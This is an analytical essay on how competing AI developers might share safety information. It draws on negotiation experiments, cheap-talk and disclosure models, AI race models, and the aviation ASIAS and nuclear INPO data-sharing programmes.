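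In the second study, 55 pairs negotiated a contract between an American and a Chinese company, and 20 of them failed to agree. Need for closure and concern for face had similar effects on the models. Pairs with a high need for closure seemed less likely to reach a deal, and pairs with a high concern for face seemed more likely to. But the test statistics for these two results (2.69 and 3.72) are below 3.84, the usual threshold for a two-sided test. The instructions told American participants to be direct and Chinese participants to be indirect, so the comparison of cultures partly reflects how well people followed those instructions.

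Liu and colleagues do not claim that convergence caused the better deals, since people who expect to agree may start to see things alike. They also cite experiments by Drolet and colleagues (1998) and Epley and colleagues (2006) in which taking the other side's perspective made joint results worse under some conditions.

### Common models and a common identity

A better test of cause and effect is to create a common model in some groups but not others. Swaab, Postmes and colleagues (2002) did something close to this in *Multiparty Negotiation Support*, with people negotiating a dispute over land planning. Only some groups had a visual display of the relevant information. In those groups, the negotiators' views of the facts converged and they reached consensus more easily. They also felt more like a single group, so the display may have worked by bringing people together as well as by informing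 them.

*Shared cognition as a product of, and precursor to, shared identity* (2007) reports three experiments designed to separate these effects. The first confirmed that communication, shared cognition, identification with the group and better joint outcomes are correlated. In the second, negotiators who identified more with the group beforehand developed more shared cognition, which led to better outcomes. In the third, the researchers manipulated shared cognition directly, which made people identify more with the group, and this led to better outcomes.

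The third experiment is the best evidence here that a common picture can improve results among negotiators. But if a common picture helps by making people feel that they belong together, it may do little for rivals who adopt it and still feel like rivals.

Engineers at rival AI developers may develop some common identity without a bonding exercise. *Identity formation in multiparty negotiations* reports that negotiators can do this by recognising what they all have in common or by getting to know each other as individuals, and that both led to more positive intentions in the negotiation. Engineers at rival developers belong to the same profession, and some are former colleagues. But their employers' interests remain opposed, and an engineer who feels close to people at another company may not have the authority to act on it.

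Companies also negotiate through teams, which can bring more information than individuals can but trust each other less. *Setting the stage for negotiations*, by Swaab, Lount and colleagues, reports four face-to-face studies of negotiations between teams. A structured conversation about superordinate goals, the larger aims that both sides hold, increased trust and the use of negotiation strategy, which in turn increased joint gain. The method worked only under certain conditions, and it requires a larger aim that both sides really hold. It gives rivals a way to use a common goal, but the studies don't show that rivals can manage without one.

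### Pairs with unlike motives

A common goal may not be enough either. Acar-Burkay, Schei and Warlop (2020), in *The Best of Both Worlds*, had 216 business students negotiate a patent licence in 108 pairs. They told half the students to maximise their own profit and the other half to maximise the pair's joint profit. Each student's chance of winning a tablet computer depended on how well they met their goal. Neither student in a pair knew the other's instructions.

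The licence fee was worth up to 2,000 points to the seller but only 800 to the buyer, and the royalty was worth up to 2,000 to the buyer but only 800 to the seller. On the third issue, the length of the licence, each year moved 150 points from one side to the other. A pair that met halfway on every issue earned 4,000 points in total, while a pair that made the best trade earned 5,200. Three pairs failed to reach a deal, and Acar-Burkay and colleagues left them out of the analysis.

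| Average for the 105 remaining pairs | Both out for own profit | Both out for joint profit | One of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Joint profit | 4,484 | 4,482 | 4,726 |
| Share of the 1,200 points available above an even split of every issue | 40% | 40% | 61% |
| Problem-solving remarks per 100 speaking turns | 7.8 | 7.3 | 9.5 |
| Contentious remarks per 100 speaking turns | 9.0 | 7.2 | 7.3 |
| Quality of the relationship (2 to 14) | 9.2 | 10.6 | 10.1 |

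Two people who both wanted the highest total did no better than two who cared only about themselves. The recordings do not show the cooperative pairs proposing compromises more often than the other pairs, although Acar-Burkay and colleagues had warned that cooperators may settle too soon for an easy compromise. The mixed pairs did more problem-solving, such as asking which issue mattered most to the other person or offering to trade one issue for another. This accounted for most of their advantage in profit.

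The experiment did not measure mental models, but those questions and offers are how negotiators discover the structure of a problem. The difference in profit is about half a standard deviation and only just statistically significant. The cooperative member of a mixed pair also may not have received a fair share of the higher total.

An earlier experiment gave a different ranking. Schei, Rognes and De Dreu (2008) put 228 students into three-person negotiations in which everyone knew each other's motives. Groups made up entirely of individualists achieved the highest joint gains, while groups of cooperators were the most satisfied. These results show that self-interested people can reach a better joint deal than people who get along well, though they do not settle which mix of motives is best.

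Acar-Burkay and colleagues also describe a meta-analysis by De Dreu and colleagues (2000), which found that cooperators earn more together than individualists do, but only when they are reluctant to give way. Companies are usually reluctant to give way, but they may also want to do better than the other side, a motive that neither of these experiments gave its participants. The individualists in the patent negotiation had no reason to mind if their opponent earned more, whereas a developer in B's position might.

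### Conditions fixed in advance

The researchers gave students a list of issues and the exact value of every option, so the negotiation had a correct structure to discover. Developers would first have to work out what the issues are, and how much a developer loses from a six-week delay may depend on what a model turns out to be able to do. Two sides might agree completely on a list of issues that leaves out the trade they need. They can also change the list during the negotiation. *Cogito, Ergo Contraho*, a set of experiments on negotiations in which people can redefine the issues, found that breaking an issue into parts and introducing a new one depend on different ways of thinking. In the first experiment, people who thought in concrete detail were more likely to break issues up.

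Most of the detailed evidence also comes from pairs of negotiators. In *Building Multiculturally Shared Mental Models (MSMM) in Multiparty Negotiations*, Adair and Liu (2011) argue that additional parties give negotiators more information to absorb and coalitions to manage, and that cultural differences make both harder. They propose, but do not test, a model of how a common understanding might still develop.

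The students negotiated once, for 25 minutes in the patent study and up to an hour in the cartoon study. Acar-Burkay and colleagues contacted their participants again seven months later, and the 87 who replied still tended to feel the same way about their opponent. But they had not needed to deal with that person again or abide by the terms.

A deal was also final once the students agreed to it, so the buyer could not fall behind on the royalties or the seller license the patent to someone else. A and B, by contrast, would each have to wonder whether the other was completing its two weeks of testing and reporting every flaw. If the students failed to agree, both sides received zero, whereas a developer that walks away from talks keeps its customers and its lead.

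The patent negotiation was closer to real rivalry in that the students could say whatever they liked about their points but were not allowed to show each other their charts. A seller who called the royalty vital might have been bluffing to get more in return for giving it up, and the buyer had no way to check.

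## How much a rival can credibly report

Economists use the term "cheap talk" for claims, like the patent seller's, that cost nothing to make and that the listener cannot check. A sensible listener will discount them but need not ignore them. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) works out how much information such claims can convey when the speaker and the listener want different things.

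### Messages nobody can check

Suppose developer A has found out how dangerous a new capability is, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (catastrophic). Its rival B knows only that every level is equally likely. A sends B a message, and B then chooses how cautious to be, on the same scale. B wants its caution to match the danger. A wants B to be more cautious than that by a fixed amount, b, which B knows. The mathematics is the same whether A worries more about accidents than B does or hopes that caution will slow B down.

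Jiang's (2025) lecture slides, *Module 4*, work through this version with a manager and shareholders in place of the developers. If the danger is x and B's caution is y, B's payoff is −(y − x)² and A's is −(y − x − b)². Each side loses the square of the distance between B's caution and the level that side prefers.

A cannot credibly report exact numbers. If b is 0.1 and B believes whatever A reports, A will report 0.6 when the danger is 0.5. Once B learns to subtract 0.1, A will report 0.7, and so on.

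A rough scale can work if its cutoffs are in the right places. Suppose A reports only whether the danger is "lower" or "higher" than 0.5, and B sets its caution at the middle of the reported half, 0.25 for "lower" and 0.75 for "higher". If the danger is 0.45, A wants B's caution to be 0.55, which is closer to 0.75 than to 0.25. A will therefore say "higher", so B can't trust that "higher" means the danger is above 0.5.

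With the cut at 0.3, B responds with 0.15 or 0.65. If the danger is exactly 0.3, A wants 0.4, which is halfway between those responses, so A does not care whether it says "lower" or "higher". A prefers "lower" when the danger is below 0.3 and "higher" when it is above 0.3, so it has no reason to lie.

The same condition sets the cuts on a scale with more grades. At each cut, the caution A wants must be midway between B's responses to the grades on either side. B responds with the middle of each grade, so the midpoint between the two responses is above the cut by a quarter of the difference between the grades' widths. That distance must equal b, so each grade is 4b wider than the one below it.

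If the lowest grade has width w, then N grades have widths of w, w + 4b, w + 8b and so on. Together they come to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be more than zero, A can convey at most N grades, where N is the largest whole number for which 2N(N − 1)b is less than 1. (Jiang's slides allow it to equal 1, but then the lowest grade would have no width.)

For b = 0.05, three grades give 0.6 and four give 1.2, so three is the limit. Subtracting 0.6 from 1 and dividing by three gives the width of the lowest grade, 0.133. The table's last column, calculated with Jiang's formula, shows how much A's message reduces the average squared error of B's best guess.

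| Extra caution A wants (b) | Most grades A can convey | Cuts | Reduction in B's uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.02, 0.09, 0.19, 0.33, 0.51, 0.74 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 81% |
| 0.10 | 2 | 0.3 | 63% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0% |

Rivals can have a partial shared mental model in this precise sense. With b = 0.05, A and B agree on which of three grades the capability belongs to and on what the grades mean, but only A knows where in the grade it lies. The two sides can make the model more complete only by bringing their interests closer together, not by talking more.

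The highest grade of warning covers the widest range of danger. With b = 0.05, A gives the same warning for every danger level from 0.467 to 1, and B responds with a caution of 0.733. B learns least when the danger is greatest, because A's warning is then hardest to tell from an exaggeration. A report of low danger is more precise because it goes against A's wish to make B cautious.

This hurts A too. Averaged over all levels of danger, A's loss equals B's loss plus b², however many grades they use. B isn't fooled on average, so A gains nothing from keeping B uncertain and would be better off if B could believe exact reports.

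N is also a ceiling that A and B may not reach. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, points out that there is always an equilibrium in which messages mean nothing. If B ignores A, then A has no reason to choose its words with care, and B is right to ignore them. Methods from team research, such as agreeing on definitions in advance, could help A and B get from there to three grades, but not to a fourth. (Sobel and Crawford's original proof contained some incorrect statements. Kono and Kandori (2021) repaired it and confirmed the theorem.)

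### When words can carry more

These limits depend on the danger varying smoothly. Suppose it could only be 0, 0.25, 0.5 or 0.75. Wolitzky uses these levels to show that honesty fails at b = 0.1875, because the next level up is closer to what A wants than the true level is. By the same reasoning, A gains nothing by exaggerating if b is 0.125 or less, because the next level up is then at least as far from what A wants as the true level is. This holds only if the danger itself comes in steps, so dividing a smooth scale into four official levels would not help.

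B may also believe A about which of two capabilities is more dangerous. Wolitzky describes a seller with two goods, each worth anything from 0 to 1 to a buyer who will take at most one. The seller wants a sale but doesn't mind which good it sells, so it can honestly say which is better. This raises the chance of a sale from a half to two thirds. Likewise, if A wants B to be more careful but doesn't mind which danger B is careful about, A could rank two dangers truthfully. But if A's next product depends on one of the two capabilities, B has reason to doubt the ranking.

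A listener can sometimes learn everything that two sources know about a danger. Suppose the listener would respond to any disagreement between them in a way that both dislike. Each source then does best to tell the truth as long as the other does. Wolitzky warns that a response both dislike may not exist. A government might have one, such as delaying both companies' models, but it would still have to be sure that the companies had not agreed to give the same false report.

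In practice, B may not know how large b is. Jiang describes work by Morgan and Stocken (2003) on stock analysts who may or may not have the same interests as investors. Investors can believe an analyst's bad news but cannot fully believe good news, since a biased analyst would report good news anyway. Likewise, B cannot fully believe a warning from A, because a competitor trying to slow B down would send the same one.

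Crawford and Sobel's model also has only one message and one response, but developers that exchange warnings for years can compare old warnings with what later happened. This gives each developer some reason to protect its reputation.

### Evidence that rivals can check

*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts cheap talk with a second group of theories, in which people can withhold information but cannot lie. *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality* (Grossman, 1981) gives the example of a seller with a box of apples. Buyers can see that the box holds at most 100 apples, but they cannot count them until after the sale.

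If the seller does not mention a number, buyers should conclude that the box is empty, because a seller with three apples would have said there were at least three. If the seller says there are at least six, there are exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said seven. The seller might as well give the exact number.

Developers that want customers to think their models are safe could push one another to publish test results. The developer with the best results publishes first. Customers then think less of those that have not published, so the next best has a reason to publish too, and this continues until only the worst is silent. Economists call this process unravelling. *Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) proves a similar result for a salesman who holds several facts about a product. Buyers assume that anything he withholds is unfavourable, so he does best to disclose everything.

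Unravelling could also work for A's warning. If B takes silence to mean that the capability is harmless, A will want to show its evidence whenever there is any danger. B could then learn exactly how dangerous the capability is from evidence it can check, even at b = 0.25, where it learns nothing from unsupported claims. Testing by outsiders is one way to produce such evidence.

However, Grossman assumes that buyers know the seller has the information, and Milgrom's proof requires a buyer who can verify the statement "I have reported everything I know". For example, suppose a developer's safety score is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1, and the developer benefits in proportion to how safe others think its model is. If everyone knows that it has run the test, it will publish whatever score it gets.

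If there is only an even chance that a developer has run the test, and it cannot prove that it hasn't, its silence may mean only that no score exists. A developer with a score below about 0.41 will then keep quiet, and outsiders who hear nothing will estimate 0.41, which is correct on average. If the chance that it ran the test is nine in ten, the threshold drops to 0.24. Confirming that a test took place would therefore make a poor result harder to hide, even if publishing the score remained voluntary.

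Unravelling also stops when publishing a score harms the developer. If publication reveals how a model works, and the harm is equivalent to 0.2 on the same scale, the developer will publish only scores above 0.4. Legal limits on what competitors may tell each other can increase the harm.

Disclosure can be incomplete even if it is free, because readers have limited time. In another version of Milgrom's model, the buyer can take in only some of the facts, and the salesman reports the most favourable ones. Similarly, if a developer has 200 test results and its audience will read only ten, it can report the ten best. A careful reader will assume that the other 190 are no better than the worst of those ten, but cannot tell how much worse they are.

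Silence is hard to interpret when others do not know what a developer wants them to believe. It may want rivals to think a capability is dangerous and customers to think it is safe. Jiang describes a similar case studied by Gigler (1994), in which a manager wants to give investors good news and competitors bad news, and ends up reporting ranges instead of exact figures. A party may also gain nothing from disclosing a fact the other side can use against it, such as how much a delay would hurt it.

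Grossman also considers qualities that nobody can verify directly. A buyer may be unable to judge how well a car is built but can easily tell when it breaks down, so the seller can offer a warranty. Offering less than a full warranty suggests that the car is poor. A developer that cannot prove its safeguards work could similarly promise to pay a large sum if its model causes a certain kind of accident. This would work for accidents the developer could afford to pay for, but would do little for a catastrophe, because there might be nobody left to collect the money.

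### Withholding and lying in groups

In most experiments on how groups share information, researchers long assumed that members wanted the best joint decision and left facts out by accident. Wittenbaum, Hollingshead and Botero (2004) argued in their review *From Cooperative to Motivated Information Sharing in Groups* that people also choose what to mention, how to say it and whom to tell to serve their own goals.

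*Hidden Profiles and Concealed Information* (Toma and Butera, 2009) reports two experiments with groups of three. The facts each person received pointed to the wrong option, and the group could find the right one only by combining what its members knew. Members who were competing with each other held back facts that no one else in the group had, but competition made no reliable difference to how often they mentioned facts that everyone already knew.

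The competing groups also made worse decisions. Their members' greater reluctance to give up their first preference explained this, and the missing facts did not. In the second experiment, mistrust helped predict how competing members shared and used information. So getting rivals to disclose more may not be enough, because they may not act on what they hear. In Crawford and Sobel's model, B knows A's motive and discounts A's message by exactly the right amount, but real competitors may discount too much.

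In *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly Thing to Do When Sharing Information* (Steinel, Utz and Koning, 2010), participants could reveal, conceal or falsify information. When the information was important and only they had it, participants with cooperative motives were honest about it, while selfish participants concealed or falsified it. A developer's test results on an unreleased model are both important and private, so rivals should expect the most distortion there.

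### When knowing more makes a race riskier

So far, both sides have been better off when B knows more about the danger. But *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build a powerful AI in which knowing how far a rival has got can make a disaster more likely.

Each team's capability is equally likely to be anything from 0 to some maximum, and each team chooses a safety level from 0 to 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety is 0.7, its AI has a 70 per cent chance of working and a 30 per cent chance of causing a disaster. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 minus its "enmity" if another team's AI works, so for a team with an enmity of 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

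If two teams have an enmity of 1 and a maximum capability of 2, and neither knows any capabilities, even its own, each has an even chance of winning. If both start at full safety, a team that makes a small cut in safety would raise its chance of winning by half the size of the cut. It would also add a risk of disaster in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal, so neither team cuts safety and there is no disaster.

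If each team knows only its own capability, it sets its safety at half that capability. A weak team takes large risks because it has little chance of winning otherwise. The chance of disaster, averaged over all possible pairs of teams, is 33 per cent.

If each team knows both teams' capabilities, the leader sets its safety level equal to its lead. A team that is ahead by 0.3 chooses a safety level of only 0.3, because if it were more careful, the other team could overtake it by cutting its own safety and still have some chance of success. The average chance of disaster rises to 42 per cent.

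The table gives the chance of disaster for other values. (The printed formula for teams that know only their own capability contains a slip when the maximum is low. The 56 per cent, and the 67 per cent in the same column, come from redoing the calculation.)

| Teams | Enmity | Maximum capability | No capabilities known | Own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
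| 2 | 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

Armstrong and colleagues write in their abstract that danger increases the more teams know about each other's capabilities. The paper itself discusses an exception, shown in the third row. When enmity is moderate and cutting corners matters a lot compared with skill, it is safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than to know only their own. With five teams and high enmity, what teams know makes little difference, and the number of teams is the larger problem.

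In this model, the team with the higher score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) add luck in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance makes a team much more likely to win. When their measure of decisiveness is 1, a team ahead by 0.3 wins about 57 per cent of the time, compared with about 86 per cent when the measure is 6.

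When teams reveal their capabilities, those that find they are far apart compete less, while those that find they are close cut corners on safety. In a very decisive race with high enmity, the second effect is larger, so openness is more dangerous than secrecy. In a less decisive race, openness is safer. In the main simulation, which has two states, an enmity of 0.9 and a maximum capability of 1.44, openness becomes more dangerous than secrecy when decisiveness rises above about 6. Knowing no team's capability is never riskier than knowing only one's own, but developers can hardly avoid learning how good their own models are.

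Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate this with earlier races. The public launch of the Soviet satellite Sputnik in 1957 showed the United States that it was close behind the Soviet Union, and the United States sped up its own programme. South Africa built nuclear weapons in secret and did not set off a race with its rivals. In the same year as Sputnik, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". The US Air Force believed the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the United States built missiles quickly. By 1961 the United States had 40 and found that the Soviet Union had four.

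Khrushchev's boast was an unsupported claim about progress. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest that credible information might have prevented the race. But true figures might have shown that the two countries were close, which can make a race more dangerous in the researchers' model. The researchers chose the cases to illustrate the model, so the cases do not test it.

They also thought in 2023 that openness suited AI, partly because experts believed human-level systems were decades away and progress was uncertain. That timeline now looks too long. If developers now expect quick and predictable progress, the race may be more decisive, and the same model gives less support for revealing who is ahead.

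Both models at first count only the winner's safety, although in practice several developers release powerful AI systems. When Emery-Xu and colleagues counted the loser's safety as well, each side took less care, because it bore the full burden of its own caution but received only part of the benefit. The teams in both models are also unable to make agreements. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, study an agreement in which a laggard gives up one kind of technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return. Both sides can have reason to keep to it without enforcement, though when the prize for winning is large, this depends on how far ahead the leader is.

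The race models are about knowing who is ahead, while A's warning is about a danger that B may also face. Ideally, A would share its evidence of the danger and keep its progress private. But A can hardly prove that a capability is dangerous without revealing that it has a model capable of it. A would need someone B trusts to check the evidence and pass on the warning without revealing whose model it was.

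## Airlines and nuclear plant operators that pool safety records

Since 2007, US airlines have sent records of mistakes and malfunctions to a go-between of this kind, the MITRE Corporation, a non-profit research organisation. MITRE pools the records and reports the dangers it finds without naming the airline. Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's global policy chief, cited the airline industry as a precedent for his company's safety work with its two main competitors. Operators of US nuclear plants have an older and quite different arrangement.

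### How a pilot's mistake reaches other airlines

The airline programme, Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), has two main confidential sources: flight recorder data on how each aircraft flew, and reports by pilots, mechanics and other staff about things that went wrong.

The mistakes that staff report are often their own. *Out Front on Airline Safety* (2018), from the US airline regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), describes a crew that landed on a taxiway instead of the runway in 2017. The crew reported the mistake and explained that they had seen only the taxiway lights, because a flooded electrical box had put out the others. The next crew could easily have made the same mistake. If the pilots had expected punishment, they might have kept quiet, and the box might have stayed flooded.

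A committee from the airline's management, the union and the FAA reads each report. It accepts the report only if the writer sent it in promptly and the mistake was inadvertent, with no sign of gross negligence, crime, alcohol, drugs or deliberate falsehood. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) lists these conditions. Nobody can use an accepted report as grounds for discipline, and federal rules shield it from public disclosure. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, has run a separate reporting scheme since 1976 and publishes those reports without names.

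The airline next removes anything that identifies the crew or the company and sends the record to MITRE, according to *FAA's Safety Data Analysis and Sharing System Shows Progress* (Department of Transportation Office of Inspector General, 2013). MITRE has a signed agreement with each participant on how it will store and use the data. Airlines file the same kind of event under different headings, so MITRE translates their reports into common categories. It then combines the reports with radar, weather and other records.

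An executive board with members from the FAA, NASA, airlines, manufacturers and unions must approve every study. The findings go to the Commercial Aviation Safety Team (CAST), which government and industry formed in 1997, and CAST decides whether anyone should act on them. Airlines adopt its measures voluntarily. They can compare their own record with the average for similar airlines. Twice a year, more than 800 safety specialists meet to share the problems they have found and their remedies.

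Competing airlines thus get a shared mental model of what can go wrong in flight. They learn nothing about each other's fares or plans, so the programme adds little to cross-understanding. It also works against transactive memory, because removing names from the records hides who knows what.

### The price of confidentiality

Airlines can leave if they stop trusting the protections. American and Delta once withdrew from the staff reporting scheme over fears that pilots would be punished, according to AVweb's *Report Critiques FAA Oversight Of Aviation Safety Action Program*. When ASIAS began to recruit business jet operators, some asked how they would benefit and how the protections worked, according to Flight Safety Foundation's *Partners and Programs*.

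Confidentiality also keeps the data from people who could use it. In 2013, the FAA had only about 70 accounts for the confidential part of ASIAS, and most of its airline inspectors never saw any of that data. The auditors surveyed inspectors and analysts, and 216 of the 292 who knew of ASIAS said that seeing national trends would improve their oversight. The FAA answered that it had never intended the data for inspecting airlines. That is reasonable, since airlines will probably file fewer reports if they expect an inspector to read them. But even the NTSB, which investigates accidents, can request data only about particular airline accidents, and it needs the executive board's approval for each request.

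### What the programme can take credit for

The Commercial Aviation Safety Team set out to cut the fatal accident rate by 80 per cent by 2007, so the rivals shared a goal, at least on safety. According to the FAA, the fatality risk of US commercial flying fell by 83 per cent between 1998 and 2008.

ASIAS began in 2007 with 11 airlines, so it cannot have contributed much to this fall. Until then, CAST had worked largely from investigations of past crashes. The FAA also credits new aircraft, regulations and other activities, and no comparison group exists to separate their effects from CAST's. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that competitors can agree on remedies for known dangers, but poor evidence that pooling confidential records improves safety.

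The evidence for pooling is more modest. Airliners carry an alarm that warns pilots when they are too close to the ground. Voluntary reports revealed that it sometimes went off when there was no danger, so pilots were starting to take it less seriously. ASIAS analysts worked out what set off the false alarms in Northern California, then found other places with the same problem. CAST adopted two remedies and reports of false alarms fell, though the FAA doesn't say by how much. By 2013, confidential ASIAS data had led to five of the 76 safety measures CAST had identified since 2007, and by 2018 ASIAS data had led to the latest 22.

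### Fifteen thousand close encounters

On 29 January 2025, an Army helicopter and a regional jet collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing all 67 people aboard. The NTSB looked for earlier signs of danger and found that between October 2021 and December 2024, airliners and helicopters near the airport had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically of each other 15,214 times. In 85 of these cases, they were within 1,500 feet horizontally and 200 feet vertically. Some of the encounters were probably routine, with one pilot keeping the other aircraft in sight, but the radar data cannot show which.

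The table lists some of the records that existed before the collision. In several cases, nobody had done the counting until the NTSB asked.

| Record | Close encounters with helicopters near the airport | Who had access |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports | 85 reports, 2020–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| Flight recorders | 78 urgent collision warnings, 2021–2024 | Airlines, ASIAS |
| FAA system for rating risky encounters | 15,214 encounters, 2021–2024 | FAA air traffic staff, ASIAS |
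| FAA system for tracking flight paths | 348 encounters within 500 feet, 2018–2025 | FAA air traffic staff |
| Army near-miss reports | None, 2019–2025 | Army |

PSA Airlines, which operated the jet, belonged to ASIAS but could not see the FAA's radar data. The Army did not belong and did not collect safety data from its helicopters. ASIAS had access to data on the 15,214 encounters but wasn't monitoring them. The flight recorder data also had a gap below 900 feet, where the jet was, because the collision-avoidance system does not tell pilots to climb or descend when they are that low.

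The FAA's air traffic organisation had access to most of the data but still missed the danger of a midair collision. Broderick reports in *FAA Data Did Not Flag Midair Collision Risks Before DCA Accident* that one of the organisation's risk tools identified no near-collisions among more than 800 incidents in the area. Price (2026) writes in *Midair Collision Involving US Army PAT25 and PSA Airlines Flight 5342* that the FAA had no standard definition of a close encounter. The NTSB listed the lack of effective data sharing and analysis among the factors that contributed to the accident.

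This looks very much like a failure of transactive memory. Each organisation held some of the knowledge, but none had a good idea of what the others held. Even a convener with excellent data does not solve this problem if it studies only the questions its board approves and no board member thinks to ask about helicopters.

Protected reports also don't make everyone feel safe. FedScoop's *FAA, DOD data silos were partly to blame* reports that NTSB chairwoman Jennifer Homendy told senators her investigators had met numerous people who were afraid to talk to them.

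### Nuclear plants and the pressure of peers

In March 1979, a reactor core at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted. A panel set up by President Jimmy Carter recommended that the industry create a body to raise its own standards, and utilities founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) later that year.

INPO sends teams of inspectors, including staff from other utilities, to watch how a plant's crew works. Around 2010 it was inspecting 104 reactors at 66 sites every 24 months, according to the Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation*. It gives each plant a rating from 1 (best) to 5, which it shares with the chief executives of the other utilities but not with the public. A bad rating can also raise the plant's premiums at the mutual insurance company that the utilities own.

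Executives appear to take INPO seriously. One told Claims Journal (2010) that when the head of INPO calls, "you call him back immediately". Another said that chief executives have to explain to their peers what they have done about a problem and with what results.

Rees's *Hostages of Each Other* is the standard history. The title refers to the industry's realization that another accident at any plant could end nuclear power everywhere, which gave every utility a stake in the safety of the worst-run plant. Rees credits INPO with a large part in the improvement that followed and calls its method communitarian regulation, in which members of an industry hold each other to a common standard.

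INPO identifies companies to one another, whereas ASIAS removes names. Pilots report mistakes because nobody will blame them, while a utility's chief executive fixes problems at a plant partly to avoid embarrassment in front of other chief executives. Embarrassing utilities carried fairly little commercial risk because most were regional monopolies in 1979, so a competitor could not use a low rating to take their customers. AI developers compete for the same customers worldwide, so showing each company's failings to the others would do them much more commercial harm.

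Nuclear power is a weaker precedent for rivals because the utilities, despite having separate owners and profits, hardly competed. After 1979 they also had an unusually strong common interest. If an accident does more damage than the plant's own insurance covers, US law requires the owners of all the other large reactors to contribute.

### The regulator behind the peers

INPO cannot close a plant, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can. In 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. INPO had criticised the plant's management for years with little effect. Once the plant was idle and losing money, INPO took its criticism to the company's directors, and the top executives soon left.

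Critics doubt that the NRC and INPO have always strengthened each other. In the 1980s, the NRC considered assessing how well companies managed their plants. The industry resisted such inspections as intrusive, and the NRC deferred to INPO's programme instead, according to Understanding Society's *Organizational factors and nuclear power plant safety* (2022). On this account, self-policing helped the industry avoid stricter public oversight.

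The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC Safety Culture* (2017) credits the NRC with restoring a good safety culture at several troubled plants. INPO was inspecting those plants too, so peer pressure had evidently not been enough. The Union also thought the culture inside the NRC was at least as bad as at those plants, which makes the regulator a less dependable backstop than the industry's success story suggests. INPO keeps its ratings confidential, so outsiders cannot easily check how much of the improvement INPO caused.

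After the Deepwater Horizon spill in 2010, the oil industry faced the question of whether nuclear power's approach to safety would work for it too. The National Commission on the BP Deepwater Horizon Oil Spill and Offshore Drilling called its chapter on industry practice *Safety is not proprietary*. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear power a leader in safety*, the commission saw clear similarities between the two industries. Companies in both needed government permission to operate and shared a reputation that depended on the worst performer. One of the commission's chairmen suggested that a new self-governing body might pass its evaluations to insurers and regulators, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). But he wanted any such body to be in addition to strong federal regulation, as Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety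 Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) notes.

### What takes the place of a common goal

Companies without a common goal cooperate on safety mainly because one company's accident harms the rest. An airline has its own reasons to want its competitors to fly safely, since a crash can frighten passengers away from flying and bring new rules for every airline.

This gives each company a reason to care about the others' safety, but a weaker reason to pay for its own. A utility would gain most if all the others spent heavily on safety while it saved money. INPO's inspections address this by letting the other utilities see which ones are saving money this way. In aviation, the FAA does much of the checking. Its inspectors check whether an airline has considered the risks that CAST and ASIAS identified, and they can watch the airline more closely if it hasn't. In serious cases, the FAA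 can revoke an airline's right to operate. Airlines are therefore under considerable pressure to adopt "voluntary" measures, even though the inspectors can't read most of the confidential data.

The regulator also helps spread the harm from one company's accident to its competitors. If passengers blame only the airline that crashed, they may switch to another, and its competitors profit. But a rule that grounds a type of aircraft affects every airline that flies it. Similarly, an AI developer could gain customers from an accident with a competitor's model, unless the public turns against AI in general or governments restrict all developers. An accident at one developer may well harm the others, but the AI industry has not had an accident comparable to Three Mile Island, and nobody knows how widely the blame would spread.

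Someone must also hold the records. Airlines would have little reason to send their worst mistakes to a competitor such as Delta, and they might send fewer to the FAA than they do to MITRE. AI developers could use the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body through which they already exchange some safety information. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic have also been planning a new standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Either body could hold records as MITRE does, but without the power to take away a developer's right to operate. No one else could do so by revoking a licence, because US developers don't need one to operate.

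Lehane said the companies needed no antitrust waiver to coordinate on safety. Senators Jim Banks and Adam Schiff have nevertheless proposed a narrow exemption that would cover information about loss of control over AI systems and cyber and biological threats.

### Where AI developers differ from airlines

Airlines can share safety records partly because the records give competitors little advantage. A report about false alarms over Northern California won't help a rival airline sell tickets. But an AI developer that proves a capability is dangerous also reveals its own progress, as A would in warning B, and may help others build a similar model. Describing a failed safeguard may help a competitor improve its product, and describing how the safeguard works certainly could.

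Being ahead also matters more in AI than in aviation. An airline that falls behind on one route can buy the same aircraft as its competitor and try again, and it does not fly faster because it learns that a competitor plans to. If AI developers believe that whoever is ahead may stay ahead, a hint about a rival's progress can change how much risk they take, as in the race models.

Frontier developers are in some ways closer to Boeing and Airbus than to airlines, because they design the technology as well as run it. Both manufacturers have taken part in CAST. But in 2018 ASIAS had 46 scheduled airlines and only five manufacturers, and most of its confidential records were about how crews flew and maintained aircraft. ASIAS is therefore a better precedent for sharing reports of how models behave in use than for sharing how developers build them.

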